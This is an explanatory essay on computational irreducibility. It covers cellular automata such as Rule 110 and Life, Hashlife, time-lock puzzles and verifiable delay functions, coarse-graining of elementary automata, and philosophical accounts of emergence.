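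Although Life is universal, *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared* (Gan, Li and Zhu, 2026) proves a new fact about its distant future without running it forward. The paper constructs two finite patterns, one a quarter-turn of the other. Each can occur in grids that are possible at arbitrarily late times, but no such grid contains both. The proof works backwards. If a grid contains the first pattern, its ancestors must contain a vertical strip of cells in a fixed arrangement, and the strip gets longer the further back one goes. The second pattern requires a horizontal strip in the same way. Far enough back, the two strips would have to cross, but they require different states for a cell where they meet. A computer checked two of the local steps in the proof.

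### Limits on speed

For a question about a definite step, the important issue is how quickly a method other than simulation could answer it. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, shows that some problems need more time than others, whatever the method. Let f(n) and g(n) be two ordinary time limits for inputs of length n. If g(n) grows faster than f(n) × log f(n), there is a yes-or-no problem that a machine can solve in about g(n) steps but no machine can solve in f(n) steps.

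The proof resembles Turing's. A machine takes the text of a program, runs the program on that text for at most g(n) steps, and gives the opposite answer. Any program that always answers within f(n) steps will finish in time if its text is long enough, and we can always lengthen the text with lines that do nothing. The machine then gives a different answer from the program on at least one input, so no program that fast can solve the problem the machine solves. The logarithm accounts for the extra steps needed to run one machine on another.

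To apply this to Rule 110, we need to know how much the emulation slows a program down. Cook's original construction took exponentially longer than the Turing machine it emulated, because an intermediate stage wrote numbers as tally marks. Neary and Woods reduced the slowdown to a polynomial in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (2006).

Given this result, the time hierarchy theorem rules out a general shortcut for Rule 110 as good as the one for Rule 90. Suppose we could find any cell at step t, from any starting row of Cook's kind, in time polynomial in the number of digits of t and the length of the row's description. We could then translate a problem that provably needs exponential time into a starting row and solve it in polynomial time, which contradicts the theorem.

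Rule 110's ability to simulate any Turing machine is still far from a proof of irreducibility. By the figures in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007), simulating t steps of a Turing machine takes about t² log t steps of Rule 110. Because of this slowdown, the argument can't rule out even a method that finds a cell's value at step n in time proportional to the square root of n.

Neary and Woods also proved that predicting t steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. According to *Life Without Death is P-complete*, directly simulating a one-dimensional automaton to find a cell t steps ahead takes on the order of t² operations on one processor, or t steps on a parallel computer that updates all the cells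 at once.

A drastic parallel speed-up would reduce those t steps to a fixed power of log t, using a polynomial number of processors. If this worked for Rule 110, it would work for every problem in P, including many where people have tried and failed to find such a speed-up. Most computer scientists therefore think a speed-up this large is impossible for Rule 110, but nobody has proved it.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes further, claiming that finding a cell's colour in Rule 110 requires simulating every step in sequence, "without shortcuts". But small shortcuts exist for every one-dimensional automaton. Natal and Al-saadi (2024), in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition*, combine k steps into one using a table that gives a cell's colour k steps later for each colouring of the 2k + 1 cells that can affect it. The table roughly quadruples in size each time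 k rises by one, so in a simulation up to row n, k can grow only in proportion to log n before making the table takes longer than using it. This reduces the time to reach row n from about n² to about n²/log n, counting each memory access as one operation.

In tests on Rule 30, ordinary programs that update many cells at once were still several times faster than the new method for any reasonable number of steps. With k = 27, the new method would overtake them after about 60 years of running, using a table of 4.5 petabytes. This meets the definition of a shortcut, but it doesn't make Rule 30 predictable in practice.

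Nobody has proved even as much about most automata as about Rule 110. Griffeath and Moore did prove the same kinds of result for Life Without Death, a version of Life in which a cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on and then never turns off. They showed that predicting it for a finite time is P-complete and that its long-term behaviour on a repeating background is undecidable.

### Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence

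The proofs of universality concern particular rules and carefully designed starting states. Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence is a conjecture that would extend universality to almost every system whose behaviour is not obviously simple, including many systems in nature and Rule 30, which nobody has proved universal. It would also make irreducibility the normal case for patterns that nobody designed, such as the one that grows from a single black cell.

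The best evidence for the principle is that a rule as short as Rule 110 is universal. Wolfram concluded on Wolfram Science that the threshold for universality is probably "remarkably easy to reach".

Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, gives another example of simple rules that can run any program. Noronha's automaton applies Rule 36 to the first cell of a row, Rule 37 to the second and Rule 5 to the third, then repeats this sequence along the row. Used alone, each rule soon produces a pattern that stands still or oscillates. Together they emulate Rule 110 exactly, if we write each white cell of Rule 110 as 100 and each black cell as 000. Three steps of the combined rules make one step of Rule 110. For example, a long stretch of black cells, 000 000 000, becomes 011 011 011, then 100 100 100, and stays the same in the third step. The black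 cells have turned white, as Rule 110 requires when both their neighbours are black.

In Noronha's simulations with random starting rows, more than 90 percent of the larger grids came to emulate Rule 110 without any designed encoding. But a random row is not a useful program for Rule 110, and the result doesn't show that the row's future is hard to compute.

*Emergent Models* (2026) points out that universality doesn't guarantee efficiency. Universal systems can also differ in other ways. Cotler and colleagues built a universal automaton in which nothing can copy itself except in trivial ways. It contains Turing machines that stop when they meet one another or reach a cell that another machine has marked. Each can carry out any computation on its own, but they can't exchange the information needed for self-replication.

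### Single patterns and Hashlife

These limits are worst-case results. They show that no method works, or works quickly, for every starting state, without establishing which states are hard. Rule 110 is universal, but an entirely white row stays white forever under it. A lone glider in Life is almost as easy to predict.

Some harder cases become easy to predict after a period of simulation. Conway originally conjectured that Life had no "puffer trains", patterns that travel forever through empty space and leave debris behind. Gosper describes a candidate whose front moved five cells every ten generations. At first its debris interacted so violently that it might have caught up with the front and destroyed it. After about 2,000 generations, the trail became regular in space and time. Since the rule is deterministic, this proved that the pattern would grow forever. Nobody knew in advance that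 it would settle down, and Gosper notes that other candidates left debris for several hundred generations before they fell apart.

Gosper's algorithm, Hashlife, makes use of such regularity wherever it occurs. It works as follows:

1. Divide the grid into square blocks whose sides are powers of two. Record each block as a list of its four quarters, and each quarter as a list of its own quarters, down to single cells.
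2. Before recording a block, check whether one with the same four quarters already exists. If it does, use the existing record.
3. For a 4 × 4 block, apply the rule to the four central cells and store the result with the block. The outer cells also depend on neighbours outside the block, so their future is still unknown.
4. For an 8 × 8 block, take nine overlapping 4 × 4 blocks and find their stored results, which together form a 6 × 6 square one generation later. Divide this into four overlapping 4 × 4 blocks and find their results too. These form the central 4 × 4 square of the original block, two generations later. Store it.
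5. Treat larger blocks in the same way. Each doubling of the side doubles the number of generations in the leap.

Hashlife takes a block of 256 × 256 cells and computes its central 128 × 128 square 64 generations later. Simulating that square alone for 64 generations would take more than a million cell updates. If the same block appears again, anywhere on the grid and at any time, Hashlife retrieves the result in one lookup. For a block with a side of 2^42 cells, the result is 2^40 generations ahead, or about 1.1 trillion.

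The records also take up little space when the grid is repetitive. An empty square with a side of 2^32 cells needs only 33 records, one for each size of block, because all four quarters of every block are the same. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) uses Hashlife as an example of how the results of earlier computation can replace later step-by-step simulation. Hashlife still predicts every cell exactly.

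In the magazine Dr. Dobb's, the programmer Tomas Rokicki described testing Hashlife on a "breeder", a pattern whose population grows with the square of the number of generations. Hashlife reached generation one trillion in less than a second and counted 1,302,083,334,180,208,337,404 live cells, more than any computer could have visited one by one in that time.

Hashlife gains little on disordered patterns. There are 2^64 possible 8 × 8 blocks, and in a disordered region large blocks rarely occur twice, so the algorithm has to compute most of their futures from scratch. Natal and Al-saadi note that it performs poorly on chaotic structures. It also spends time maintaining its records, which is why Rokicki found it slower than a conventional program at the beginning of most runs. When Gosper ran the puffer train, the speed doubled every two or three minutes, but only after the initial explosion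 had settled into oscillation.

Even skipping ahead trillions of generations doesn't settle what a pattern will eventually do. In December 2000 Nick Gotts asked whether anyone could run Hashlife on a 52-cell pattern that he believed would keep growing with the square of time. Rokicki wrote his own version of the program and ran the pattern for many trillions of generations, and it grew at that rate throughout. This is strong evidence that the growth will continue, but it isn't a proof like the one that the regular trail behind Gosper's puffer train provides.

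## Repeated squaring: a shortcut for those who know the factors

Some processes have a shortcut that only certain people can use. The person who sets a time-lock puzzle can calculate its final state in about a second, while everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to work through every step, and there may be trillions. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, proposed using these puzzles to encrypt a message so that nobody can read it until a chosen time has passed. For example, a bidder could seal a bid until an auction closes, or a diarist could lock a diary for fifty years.

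### How a time-lock puzzle works

Rivest and colleagues wanted a computation in which each step needs the result of the one before, so that extra computers would hardly help. They compared it to pregnancy, since two women can't have a baby in four and a half months. Encrypting the message with a key that one computer could find in about a year by trying every possibility would not guarantee that delay. A thousand computers could divide up the keys and finish in nine hours, and a lucky solver might find the right key on the first day.

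The setter picks two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product N, along with a starting number a and a number of steps t. At each step, the solver squares the current number, divides by N and keeps the remainder. The setter has added the last remainder to the key that unlocks the message, so whoever finds that remainder can subtract it to get the key and read the message.

Each squaring doubles the exponent, so after t steps the solver has the remainder of a^(2^t). Repeated squaring was the fastest method for the bacteria because the exponent was only the number of generations, but here the exponent is 2^t, so even repeated squaring takes t operations.

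A puzzle with N = 77 = 7 × 11, a starting value of 2 and ten squarings is small enough to solve by hand. The third squaring gives 16² = 256 = 3 × 77 + 25, so the remainder is 25.

| Squarings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 77 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 25 | 9 | 4 | 16 | 25 | 9 | 4 | 16 |
| Exponent of 2, less multiples of 60 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 4 |

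The shortcut uses φ(N) = (p − 1)(q − 1), here 6 × 10 = 60. By Euler's theorem, if a shares no factor with N, then a^φ(N) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. We can therefore subtract multiples of 60 from the exponent of 2 without changing the remainder. Ten squarings give the exponent 2^10 = 1024, which is 17 × 60 + 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16, the same as in the table.

For a large t, the setter first finds the remainder when 2^t is divided by φ(N). This takes about log t squarings, as in the bacteria example. Raising a to that smaller exponent then takes about as many squarings as N has binary digits, plus some multiplications.

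With N = 77, a solver who doesn't know the factors could also notice that the remainders repeat in the order 4, 16, 25, 9. Rivest and colleagues expected that noticing the cycle would almost never make a puzzle easier if the primes were large and chosen at random, because the cycle would be far too long.

### What a solver without the factors can do

The number 77 is easy to factor, but nobody has published a practical method for factoring the product of two large enough primes on an ordinary computer. Finding φ(N) directly is no easier, because anyone who knew it could work out the factors from p + q = N − φ(N) + 1. For N = 77, φ(N) is 60, so the two primes add up to 18 and multiply to 77, and they must be 7 and 11.

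This does not rule out a fast method that avoids φ(N). Rivest and colleagues wrote only that there "seems to be no faster way" than t squarings in sequence. Cryptographers have since proved that any speed-up would be as hard as factoring N, but only for methods that obtain new remainders by multiplying ones they already have.

A solver can also factor N first and then use the shortcut. The time needed to factor N doesn't depend on t, so this is faster than squaring when t is large enough. The setter must therefore choose an N that would take much longer to factor than the puzzle is supposed to last. *Time Capsule* (goulov and ice, 2019) describes a puzzle from a hacking contest that didn't meet this requirement. Contestants could factor its N, and the contest recorded 120 solutions.

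### The 35-year puzzle

In April 1999 Rivest set a time-lock puzzle called LCS35, designed to take 35 years to solve, to celebrate 35 years of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. The laboratory had filled a time capsule and planned to open it when someone solved the puzzle. According to The Register (2019), the puzzle required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings, and N had 616 digits. Someone who knows the factors of N can get the same answer with about 2,100 squarings, using 46 to reduce the exponent and a little over 2,000 to raise 2 to the reduced exponent.

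In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest later explained how he had chosen the number of squarings. He estimated that a 1999 computer could do 3,000 squarings a second, or about 95 billion a year. At that speed, the puzzle would have taken more than 840 years. But he assumed computers would get 22 percent faster every year until 2012 and 7.5 percent faster every year after that, reaching about 195,000 squarings a second by 2034.

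Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019, about 15 years early. His computer had worked on it for three years and three months according to Rivest's *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019), or three and a half years according to *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, an announcement by MIT CSAIL, the laboratory's successor. Either way, his consumer PC averaged more than 700,000 squarings a second, nearly four times what Rivest had expected of computers in 2034. A team called Cryptophage finished on 10 May after only two months of computation, using a programmable chip and a new squaring algorithm to average about 15 million squarings a second.

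Both solutions made each squaring faster but still did all 80 trillion, without a shortcut. Rivest commented that this basic challenge "remains unbroken".

The hidden message contained a birthday greeting to the laboratory and a number that reveals one of the factors of N. Anyone who has that number can check Fabrot's answer with about 2,100 squarings, or find the remainder after a quadrillion squarings almost as quickly. In May 2019 Rivest set a new puzzle, which is expected to take at least 15 years to solve, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

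### Verifiable delay functions

A verifiable delay function (VDF) takes a long, fixed sequence of steps to compute, but anyone can check its result quickly. VDFs can be used to generate random numbers that nobody can manipulate. The blockchain Ethereum, for example, combines random contributions from many participants. The last participant can work out the result in advance and withhold their contribution if the result is unfavourable. If a VDF made computing the result take longer than the time allowed for contributing, the last participant would have to decide whether to contribute without knowing the result.

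The Ethereum Foundation first planned to use repeated squaring, but this requires someone to create N, and anyone who knows its factors can skip the delay. The foundation wanted many participants to create N jointly so that none of them would learn the factors. An audit by the company ZenGo found an attack on this procedure, according to *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot* by Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues.

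The foundation then turned to a function with no secret factors. Khovratovich, Maller and Tiwari (2022) called it a "candidate sequential function" in *MinRoot* and offered rewards for research into attacks on it. Each round of MinRoot adds two numbers and takes the fifth root of the sum modulo a prime with about 256 binary digits. Taking the root normally requires a few hundred multiplications, nearly all of them in sequence, while checking it takes only three, to raise the answer to the fifth power. Without the additions between roots, anyone could combine a series of roots into a single exponent and reduce it, because everyone knows φ of a prime (it is the prime minus one).

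MinRoot's designers wanted no attacker to be more than twice as fast as the standard implementation, however many processors the attacker used. In 2023 a group of cryptographers met at the foundation's request and found an attack in three days. *Analysis of MinRoot*, by Leurent, Mennink and colleagues, describes the attack, which uses the fact that the root of a product is the product of the roots. An attacker can calculate the roots of many small primes in advance, then use a huge number of processors to search in parallel for a way to express the current number in terms of those primes. Multiplying the stored roots then gives the answer. Herold and colleagues reported that with 2^25 processors (about 34 million) and a memory of size 2^40, this is faster than using one processor. How much faster depends on how quickly the processors can communicate.

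The attacker still has to go through every round, and does far more computation in total, so this attack isn't a shortcut. But it showed that using many processors at once can speed up a round, which had been assumed impossible for MinRoot and two older functions, Sloth++ and VeeDo. A larger prime would defend against this attack. Herold and colleagues were more worried that cryptographers don't yet know which attacks to look for, and they advised against using VDFs in Ethereum for the time being.

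*Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026) points out that even a truly sequential function may be insecure if an attacker can profit by buying faster hardware. On LCS35, the Cryptophage team's chip was about 20 times as fast as Fabrot's PC.

### Shortcuts that depend on knowledge

Anyone who knew the factors could find the number LCS35 asked for with about 2,100 squarings, while Fabrot needed 80 trillion. A claim that a process has no shortcut is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the predictor knows.

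The formal definition of irreducibility doesn't account for this, because it depends only on whether a faster program exists, not on whether anyone can write it. For LCS35, a short program with the factors of N built in finds the remainder after any number of squarings. The sequence is therefore reducible by that definition, and was in 1999, when hardly anyone could have written the program. To describe Fabrot's position, we would have to require a single program that takes N as input and works for every N.

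Rivest and colleagues based the puzzle on a generator by Blum, Blum and Shub, which produces random-looking bits by repeated squaring modulo N. Anyone who knows the factors of N can jump to any position in the output. Someone who tested the bits for patterns without knowing the factors would probably find none, just as Wolfram found none in the centre column of Rule 30. Failing to find patterns with statistical tests is therefore weak evidence that no shortcut exists. The comparison doesn't make it likely that Rule 30 has a similar shortcut, since Rivest and colleagues deliberately built theirs into N.

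### Shortcuts that depend on representation

In *Exploring Wolfram's Notion of Computational Irreducibility with a Two-Dimensional Cellular Automaton*, Reisinger, Martin and colleagues (2013) argued that irreducibility can also depend on how we represent a problem. They cited the game mentioned earlier, which appeared irreducible once they had translated it into an equivalent form.

A simpler pair of equivalent games shows what a change of representation can do. Two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, without repeats, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Now write the numbers in a square:

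| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do, so the game is noughts and crosses. People find this form much easier because they can see a line more quickly than they can find a sum. The form makes almost no difference to a computer, because translating between the games takes only a nine-entry table.

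If translating takes little computation, a shortcut for one version also works for the other, because one can translate the starting state, apply the shortcut, and translate the result back. Zwirn proved a similar result for his formal definition. If one can convert the nth term of either of two sequences into the nth term of the other as quickly as his definition requires for stand-ins, either both sequences are irreducible or neither is. So if the translation between Reisinger and colleagues' versions is this fast, the translated game only looks irreducible.

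A change of representation can make any process look simple if translating back takes a lot of computation. For example, we could label each row of Rule 30's pattern with its step number. The rule for the labels is "add one", so finding the label a billion steps ahead takes a single addition. But to turn that label back into a row of black and white cells, we would have to run Rule 30, so the relabeling saves no work.

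The shortcut in the time-lock puzzle depends on both a change of representation and knowledge of φ(N). If we describe each remainder by its exponent, as in the last line of the table for N = 77, squaring the remainder doubles the exponent. Anyone can describe the remainders this way, but only someone who knows φ(N) can keep the exponent small. Without φ(N), the exponent for LCS35 would grow to about 80 trillion binary digits, and raising 2 to that power would again take about 80 trillion squarings.

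According to Zwirn, Reisinger and colleagues acknowledged that a better test would be to start with an automaton that Wolfram considers irreducible and look for an equivalent system with predictable rules. But finding one would not show that irreducibility depends on representation. If translating Rule 30 into a predictable system took little computation, Zwirn's theorem would imply that Rule 30 had never been irreducible.

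## Coarse-graining 256 cellular automata: predicting large patterns without the details

Coarse-graining discards some of the details of a process, unlike a translation that keeps them all and so can only reveal a shortcut that was already there. It involves grouping cells into larger units and looking for a rule that governs the units without referring to the cells inside them, much as the gas law relates pressure to temperature without referring to molecules. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tried this on all 256 elementary cellular automata in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004) and described the work more fully in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). They coarse-grained 240 of the 256, including Rule 110, but some of the coarse rules predict almost nothing.

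### When a coarse rule is valid

Coarse-graining divides a row into blocks of N cells and replaces each block with one coarse cell. A projection assigns a colour to each possible block, and the coarse cell takes that colour. For example, a projection for blocks of three cells could assign black to 111 and white to the other seven possible blocks. Many different rows produce the same coarse row.

There are then two ways to find the coarse row N steps later:

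- Run the original rule for N steps, then colour the blocks.
- Colour the blocks at the start, then apply the coarse rule once.

Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted a coarse rule only if, for every possible starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then projecting gives the same result as projecting first and then running the coarse rule for one step. That is, P(f^N(a)) = g(P(a)), where a is the starting row, f is the original rule, g is the coarse rule and P is the projection. Projection and evolution are then said to commute. If this holds for one coarse step from every row, it holds for any number of coarse steps, because the row at the end of each step is a possible starting row for the next.

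One coarse step corresponds to N original steps because an influence can travel at most N cells, the width of a block, in that time. The new state of a block therefore depends only on the block and its two neighbours, so we can test a projection by checking every way of colouring 3N cells. Blocks of three cells give 512 cases. If two cases look the same after projection but lead to blocks that are projected to different colours, no coarse rule can be right about both, and the projection fails.

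Most projections fail, including natural ones. In Rule 146, for example, a cell turns black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Suppose we colour a block of three cells black if at least two of them are black, and white otherwise. Then 000 000 000 and 001 000 000 both become three white blocks. Three steps later, the middle block is 000 in the first case and 101 in the second, so the same three white blocks would have to produce a white block in one case and a black block in the other.

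Simulating a valid coarse rule with blocks of N cells takes about N² times fewer updates than simulating the original rule, because it has N times fewer cells to update and N times fewer steps. This is a constant-factor speedup, like that from faster hardware. The coarse description provides a shortcut only if the coarse rule is itself easy to predict.

### Rule 146 in blocks of three

Colouring only the block 111 black does work for Rule 146. The coarse rule is then Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Here is an example in which all the cells outside the row are white:

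| Step of Rule 146 | Cells | Coarse row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `000 111 111 111 000` | `0 1 1 1 0` |
| 1 | `001 011 111 110 100` | |
| 2 | `010 001 111 100 010` | |
| 3 | `101 010 111 010 101` | `0 0 1 0 0` |

Applying Rule 128 once to 01110 also gives 00100, because only the middle coarse cell has black cells on both sides.

We can prove that this always works. Under Rule 146, three adjacent cells can all be black only if the five cells centred on them were all black one step earlier. (The other possibilities for the left cell's old neighbourhood, 001 and 100, lead to a contradiction within two cells.) So a block's three cells can all be black only if all nine cells of the block and its two neighbours were black three steps earlier. Conversely, nine black cells always leave three black cells after three steps, so a block ends up black exactly when all three blocks started black, which is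 Rule 128.

Rule 128 has a simple formula, because every stretch of black cells loses one cell at each end per step. A stretch of 1,000 black blocks, or 3,000 black cells, will shrink to exactly 200 black blocks after 400 coarse steps, which are 1,200 steps of Rule 146. Calculating this takes one multiplication and one subtraction. Rule 146 also produces a seemingly random pattern around the shrinking stretch, but the coarse description predicts only that this pattern contains no black blocks.

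### Relevant and irrelevant detail

If the outer blocks in the example had started as 010 and 001 instead of 000, the same fifteen cells would read 000 000 111 010 000 after three steps of Rule 146. Three of the five blocks would differ from those in the table, but the coarse row would still be 00100. Israeli and Goldenfeld call a detail relevant if changing it affects later cells, as it does here. They found that a small change of this kind in Rule 146 can produce differences that keep spreading for as long as the automaton runs. The coarse description can leave these differences out because they never change the colour of a block.

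A detail is irrelevant if changing it leaves every individual cell the same N steps later. With blocks of six cells, Rule 146 has two pairs of blocks whose differences disappear in this way. Merging the blocks in each pair reduces the 64 possible blocks to 62 colours. The resulting coarse automaton still reproduces all the long-term behaviour of Rule 146, so it is just as complicated.

How much a coarse-graining can simplify a system depends on whether it discards relevant detail. If it removes only irrelevant detail, the description gets shorter but the pattern stays just as disordered. Discarding relevant detail can turn a disordered pattern into a simple one, but anyone who later wants that detail has to go back to the original rule.

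### The search and its results

Israeli and Goldenfeld could not derive a valid projection from a rule, so they had to search for one. They tried every two-colour projection of blocks of up to four cells. For blocks of N cells, there are 2^(2^N) − 2 such projections, excluding the two that give every block the same colour. That is 254 for N = 3 and 65,534 for N = 4, but more than four billion for N = 5.

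They also used a method that discards as little information as possible. It starts by merging two blocks into one colour and keeping all the others distinct. If two cases that now look the same have different results, it merges those results as well. It continues until no such contradictions remain or all the blocks have merged into one colour. If it is run from every possible starting pair, it will find a valid projection for a given N if one exists, though the coarse rule may need dozens of colours.

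The 240 rules that were successfully coarse-grained included some from each of Wolfram's four informal classes, which range from rules that settle into a uniform row to rules that look random or produce interacting structures. A coarse rule never looked more complicated than the original. Rule 90 can be coarse-grained to itself by grouping cells into pairs and colouring a pair black if exactly one of its cells is black.

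Rule 184, a simple model of single-lane traffic, gave one of the more useful results. A black cell is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise waits. Israeli and Goldenfeld coloured blocks of two cells white, grey or black according to whether they held zero, one or two cars. The coarse rule then shows where the road is empty, flowing freely or jammed, except for some grey blocks at the edges of jams. It ignores which of the two cells a lone car occupies.

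Rule 110 was the most important test because it can run any program. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of five, colouring the block 01010 black and the other 31 white. The coarse rule is Rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step and keeps it white.

This works because Rule 110 can never produce 01010. Under this rule, a cell ends up white only if it and its right neighbour were both white, or if it and both its neighbours were black. Suppose that 01010 did appear, and consider its middle cell:

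- If the middle cell and its right neighbour were white, the right neighbour could turn black only if the last of the five cells was black. But then that last cell had a white neighbour, so it would have stayed black instead of being white.
- If the middle cell and both its neighbours were black, the second cell could stay black only if the first cell was white. But then the first cell had a black cell on its right, so it would have turned black.

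Mapping Rule 110 to Rule 0 therefore shows only that one of the 32 possible blocks won't appear after the start. If the other 31 were equally likely, this would provide about 0.05 of the five bits needed to describe a block. We can't learn from it where the gliders are or whether the program they are running will stop. Israeli and Goldenfeld added "however trivial" when they called this coarse-grained behaviour predictable.

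Their other coarse-grainings of Rule 110 keep nearly all of its complexity. With blocks of six cells, they could merge only two of the 64 possible blocks. With blocks of twelve, they could remove 1,131 of the 4,096 colours, but this discarded only irrelevant detail, so the coarse rule is as hard to predict as Rule 110.

They concluded that irreducible systems can become predictable at a coarser level. But they treated universality as proof of irreducibility, which it isn't. Their examples from the elementary cellular automata also support the conclusion only weakly. Rule 110 is universal but becomes predictable only in a trivial way. Rule 146 has a useful coarse description, but nobody has proved that it is irreducible or even universal.

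Their best example is a universal automaton with 14 colours designed by Albert and Culik. Where the design left the rule open, Israeli and Goldenfeld made cells keep their colour. They could then reduce the automaton to four colours that never change. The coarse description shows where three kinds of persistent structure will remain but leaves out the more complicated activity. They also pointed out that one can build an example by giving every cell a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows Rule 128. Ignoring the letters leaves a predictable automaton, but only because the digits never depended on the letters.

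### The sixteen rules that resisted

The 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. They suspected that their computers were too slow, but didn't know whether these rules are special instead.

They argued that large blocks should make a coarse rule easier to find. For blocks of four, the table that gives the next state of a block has 4,096 entries of four bits each, yet the eight bits of the original rule generate all of it. Larger blocks make the table more regular for its size, which seems to help. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules had a valid two-colour projection, compared with one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour rules. In further experiments, making a random rule more regular also made it more likely to have a valid projection.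 They conjectured that almost every automaton can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale, but they had no proof, and "almost every" could still exclude these 16.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search to blocks of seven, for which there are about 3.4 × 10^38 two-colour projections. Their program assigns colours to blocks one at a time and abandons a partial assignment as soon as it causes a contradiction. For example, suppose it is checking projections from Rule 196 to Rule 192 with blocks of two, and has coloured 00 white and 01 black. Two steps of Rule 196 leave the middle block of 00 01 00 unchanged, so it should still be black. But under Rule 192, a black cell between two white cells turns white, so the program can skip all four projections that begin this way. With blocks of four, it needed about 80 million comparisons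 instead of nearly 17 billion.

Song and Grochow found 56 new mappings between elementary rules with blocks of five or six, and blocks of seven added none. Most of these mappings are not very informative. In their list, 32 lead to Rule 0 or Rule 255, which turns every cell black, and another 12 lead to Rule 204, which changes nothing. Only four lead to Rule 128 or its black-and-white counterpart.

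They found no coarse rule for any of the 16 resistant rules. They also found none for another four rules using blocks of up to seven, but Israeli and Goldenfeld had already coarse-grained those four with a supercomputer. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, had also searched up to blocks of seven. According to Song and Grochow, this algorithm looks for any coarse rule rather than one specified in advance. Dzwinel and Magiera titled a 2015 paper *Irreducible elementary cellular automata found*, but Song and Grochow, who cite it, still considered it an open question in 2020 whether the 16 rules can be coarse-grained. When a search fails up to one block size, larger blocks might still work. Even a proof that no blocks work would not show that a rule is irreducible, because a shortcut might not use blocks.

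Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 can't be mapped to Rule 0 at any block size. As Song and Grochow point out, a rule can be mapped to Rule 0 only if there is some block it can't produce. In Rules 30 and 45, switching a cell's left neighbour always switches its new colour. In Rules 106 and 154, switching the right neighbour does the same. So for any row we want to produce, we can work out a previous row one cell at a time, choosing each neighbour to give the colour we need. These rules can therefore produce every block. Any coarse descriptions they have must be less trivial than the one for Rule 110.

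### Emergence and simulation

Philosophers call a feature of a whole system emergent if it seems new or unpredictable given what we know about the parts. Tabatabaei Ghomi describes two traditional explanations. Strong emergence means the feature is something over and above the parts, as some philosophers believe about consciousness. Weak emergence means only that we don't yet understand the system well enough, so scientific progress should eventually explain the feature.

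The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a version in between, often called computational emergence, in which an emergent feature follows entirely from the behaviour of the parts but can be derived only by simulating their interactions. To find the position of the ball in a pinball machine, for example, we have to follow it from one bumper to the next. An ideal pendulum doesn't need to be simulated, because its position at any time t is given by the formula A cos(ωt), where A is the size of the swing and ω depends on its frequency.

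But before people invented trigonometry, they would have had to follow the pendulum step by step too, and someone may eventually discover a formula for pinball. Bedau's answer relies on irreducibility. If the process is irreducible, no formula exists, and even a being with perfect knowledge and unlimited intelligence would have to simulate it. Emergence would then be an objective fact about the system rather than a sign of our ignorance.

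Philippe Huneman added that interesting cases of emergence also need stable regularities at a higher level. In his account, the irreducibility of the small-scale process disappears at the larger scale, as in a coarse-graining.

Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that irreducibility can't guarantee as much unpredictability as these accounts need. He considers several ways to define it:

- If it means undecidability, it rules out a single method that works in all cases. Scientists could still have many methods, each of which works for a large group of cases.
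- If it means that no method has a slower-growing cost, it guarantees an advantage only as the number of steps goes to infinity. Short runs can go the other way, as with the bacteria.
- If it means that prediction is NP-hard (at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast exact method), it rules out only exact answers, assuming that no such method exists. Good approximations may be easy to find, as they often are for the problem of seating wedding guests near their friends and away from their enemies.

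He argues that this leaves Bedau with a dilemma. Bedau can call a system emergent if it is impossible to predict with complete accuracy in all cases and at all times. But no scientist can predict any real physical system that well, so everything in nature would be emergent and the term would no longer separate some systems from others. If Bedau instead accepts a lower standard of prediction, irreducibility no longer guarantees that prediction is impossible, and whether something is emergent depends on how much precision the observer wants. Computational emergence then has no clear advantage over ordinary weak emergence.

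He thinks treating emergence as a matter of degree doesn't solve the problem. Paul Hovda suggested measuring it by the amount of simulation needed to derive a feature, but acknowledged that this amount depends on the formal language and on what we count as a step, so it isn't a fact about the system alone.

### How strong the dilemma is

Zwirn doesn't mention Tabatabaei Ghomi, but his account of emergence can be used to make the best reply. He separates the objective part of emergence, which is that no method avoids the intermediate steps, from the subjective part, which is that the result surprises us. A being that could run thousands of steps in its head might not be surprised by Langton's ant, but it would still have to run them. His formal definition of irreducibility doesn't mention an observer or a standard of precision.

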